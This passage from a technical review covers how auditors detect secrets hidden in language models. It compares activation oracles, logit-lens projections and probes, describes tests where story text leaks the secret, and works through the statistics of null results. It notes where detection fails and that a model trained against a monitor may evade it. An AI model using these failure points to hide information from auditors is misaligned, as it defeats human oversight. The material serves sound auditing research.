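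No internal method was best for every secret. Autoencoder descriptions were the most useful for gender but almost useless for the encoded instruction on ordinary prompts, where similar tokens worked best. An auditor who tried only similar tokens on the gender models would have had 57.9% accuracy on direct prompts, not far above guessing. Yet the same models revealed the user's gender more than 95% of the time when they had to finish a sentence about it.

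Having the model finish a sentence worked badly for the secret words because training had strongly suppressed the English word. The results were notably better when Cywiński and colleagues asked for the word in another language. An output test can therefore miss a secret because of how it prompts the model, so an auditor should test both outputs and hidden states.

### Translating hidden states into text

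An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, followed by a question such as "What is the secret word in this text?" At each placeholder, they change the oracle's own state g to

g + |g| · v/|v|,

where v is a hidden state from the model under test. The oracle thus receives the direction of v at a length it can handle. They trained it on about a million examples, which included questions about system prompts, yes/no classification and predicting nearby text, but no hidden states from secret-keeping models.

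On direct prompts, the oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method. For the encoded instruction it scored 59%, compared with 52%, though finishing a sentence still worked far better there. The secret-word comparison may not be exact, because the 4% comes from three models and Karvonen and colleagues describe a set of 20. The difference still suggests that some of the refusals left a trace of the word in the hidden states that the earlier methods could not detect, so an inactive secret only partly explains their failure.

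A candidate list makes an oracle much more sensitive. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on models hiding one of 20 words. Each oracle answered 6,000 times, once for every combination of 20 words, 100 prompts and three questions. In one version, the oracle wrote its answer freely. In the other, the researchers computed the probability it assigned to each of the 20 words and took the most probable word as its answer. Random guessing from the list would be right 5% of the time.

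| Model | Free answer | Choice from 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% |

Nearly all the wrong free answers named none of the 20 words. The oracle often wrote "secret" or "password" instead, and such generic answers take probability away from the right one. On the same samples, the oracle picked the secret word 32–48% of the time when choosing from the list. In 44–64% of all samples, it never named the secret in 20 free tries, but it picked the right word from the list in about a quarter of these. An oracle's failure to name a secret is therefore weak evidence that the hidden state contains no information about it.

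Asking the Gemma-2-9B oracle for its confidence didn't help, because its stated confidence was 100% almost every time. The probabilities it gave the listed words were far more informative. The half of its choices with the highest probabilities were right at least nine times out of ten. However, the method always picks a word from the list, even if the model has a different secret or none. An auditor who isn't sure that there is a secret should run the same list on the original model to see which words the oracle tends to pick anyway.

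Bersia and Gaintseva found that training an oracle on the suspect model made it worse at naming the secret. They tested oracles on models that had learned, from the game data alone, to give hints about a secret word. An oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret. Linear probes could still read the word inside the oracles that failed to say it.

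This is plausibly the contrast problem again. Every training example contains the trace of the secret, whatever the right answer is, so the oracle may learn to ignore it. For models trained to refuse, the differences between oracles were smaller, but matching the secret still gave no reliable advantage.

### Secrets that show in a model's writing

A secret can also affect a model's replies to unrelated requests. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven large language models a secret word in the system prompt, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. No story contained the word, but one model whose secret was "violin" wrote about a slender stringed instrument with a bow.

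Holtzman and West measured such leaks by showing a reader model two stories written with different secrets and asking which one went with a given word. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. Some readers strongly favored the first story, so every pair was shown in both orders to cancel this bias. The 15 words form 105 pairs, and asking about both words in both orders gives 420 trials per model. In a second condition, the writer had to avoid any theme or image connected with the secret. In a separate test, the reader had up to 20 attempts to name the word from a single story.

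| Model | Told not to reveal | Told to avoid all associations | Word named within 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 of 30 |

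When told to avoid all associations with the secret, most models wrote stories so unlike it that the reader picked the wrong story. For example, a model hiding "patience" wrote about a man smashing plates and speeding down a highway. As with the reversed deception probes, flipping the reader's answers would raise its accuracy for GPT-5.4 from 8.8% to 91.2%.

The 420 trials reuse the same 15 stories, so they are not independent, and the paper overstates the statistical significance of its results. Gemini's 44.6% may well be due to chance. GPT-5.4's 41.9% is more credible as a reversed signal, because the model also scored below 50% with two other sets of words. The scores above 70% are too high for this problem to explain.

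The secret was in the prompt every time, so any null result in this study was a failure to detect it. Short jokes gave scores between 46% and 55%, mostly because the models told the same jokes whatever the secret was. Opus used one joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words. Scores also depended on which model read the stories, as DeepSeek matched 78% of its own stories correctly and Opus matched 87% of them.

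Sometimes the secret can be found only by comparing several replies. When Sonnet had to avoid all associations with the secret word, it set at least ten of its 15 stories in a lighthouse. When the secret was "lighthouse", it set the story in a hospital waiting room. Nobody could guess the word from that story alone, but the missing lighthouse is conspicuous when the stories are compared.

Holtzman and West put the secrets in the model's prompt, not its weights, and did not probe its hidden states. Their results are still a reason for an auditor to read a model's stories after a probe has found nothing. A secret can influence many choices of setting, character and imagery in a 450-word story, while a probe may test only one layer and one token position.

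### Ten candidates, ten null results

Suppose an auditor suspects that a model hides one of ten words. The auditor runs 200 prompts through this model and the original model, and takes the difference between their average hidden states at one layer. The auditor then projects this difference onto ten preset directions, one for each word, taken from the output matrix as in the logit lens.

The auditor compares each candidate's projection with the projections of 1,000 ordinary nouns. A nonzero projection alone would not be evidence of the secret, because the training has moved the hidden states for many other reasons. A candidate counts as detected if at most four of the nouns score higher, and none of the ten candidates is detected. Under this rule, each candidate has about a 0.5% chance of being detected by accident, and the chance of at least one accidental detection among the ten is about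 5%.

If the scores are roughly normal, the test has 80% power to detect a secret if holding it raises its word's score by 3.4 standard deviations of the nouns' scores, but only 28% power if the rise is 2 standard deviations. Using more prompts would hardly increase the power, because most of the noise comes from differences between words.

Suppose the rise would be 3.4 standard deviations, and that before the test the auditor put the chances at 50% for no secret, 40% for one of the ten words and 10% for some other word. After ten null results, those chances become about 73%, 12% and 15%, so an unlisted secret is more likely than it was before the test. If the prompts had a 50% chance of making a secret active, the probability of no secret rises only to 60%.

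The list can extend beyond ten candidates, but a longer list requires a stricter threshold. With 1,000 candidates, the secret would have to raise its word's score by 4.7 standard deviations for the test to keep the same power. The list also has to include the right kind of candidate, and no list of nouns would have included an encoded instruction.

Another layer might have given a different result. In Qwen3.6-27B, the oracle that Torrielli and colleagues used was right only 6% of the time at the middle layer, about as often as a blind guess, and several times more often at three-quarters of the depth. In Gemma-2-9B, the oracle worked best at a quarter of the depth, while Cywiński and colleagues chose a layer at about three-quarters for their own methods on the same kind of model. The best layer therefore seems to depend on the method as well as the model.

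Token position matters in a similar way. Karvonen and colleagues got better results for secret words from the marker that opens the assistant's turn than from the whole prompt, but the reverse was true for the other secrets. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) also reads secret words at the start of the assistant's turn, on the grounds that the model settles on its hinting strategy there.

The auditor's 200 prompts may not have activated the secret. Bersia and Gaintseva applied the output matrix to the same kind of average difference. The secret word stood out clearly when cooperative models gave hints. When the models refused or answered unrelated requests, some results were close to those for shuffled labels, particularly for the models trained to refuse. Asking the suspect model for hints, or telling it to think about its secret, would be a better test than asking it about the weather.

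The auditor can check several of these points at once by training a copy of the original model to keep a known word secret and running the same test on it, as with the planted signals described earlier. If the test misses the word, the ten null results are weak evidence that a secret is absent. Even if the test finds the word, it could miss a secret in a model that was trained against a monitor.
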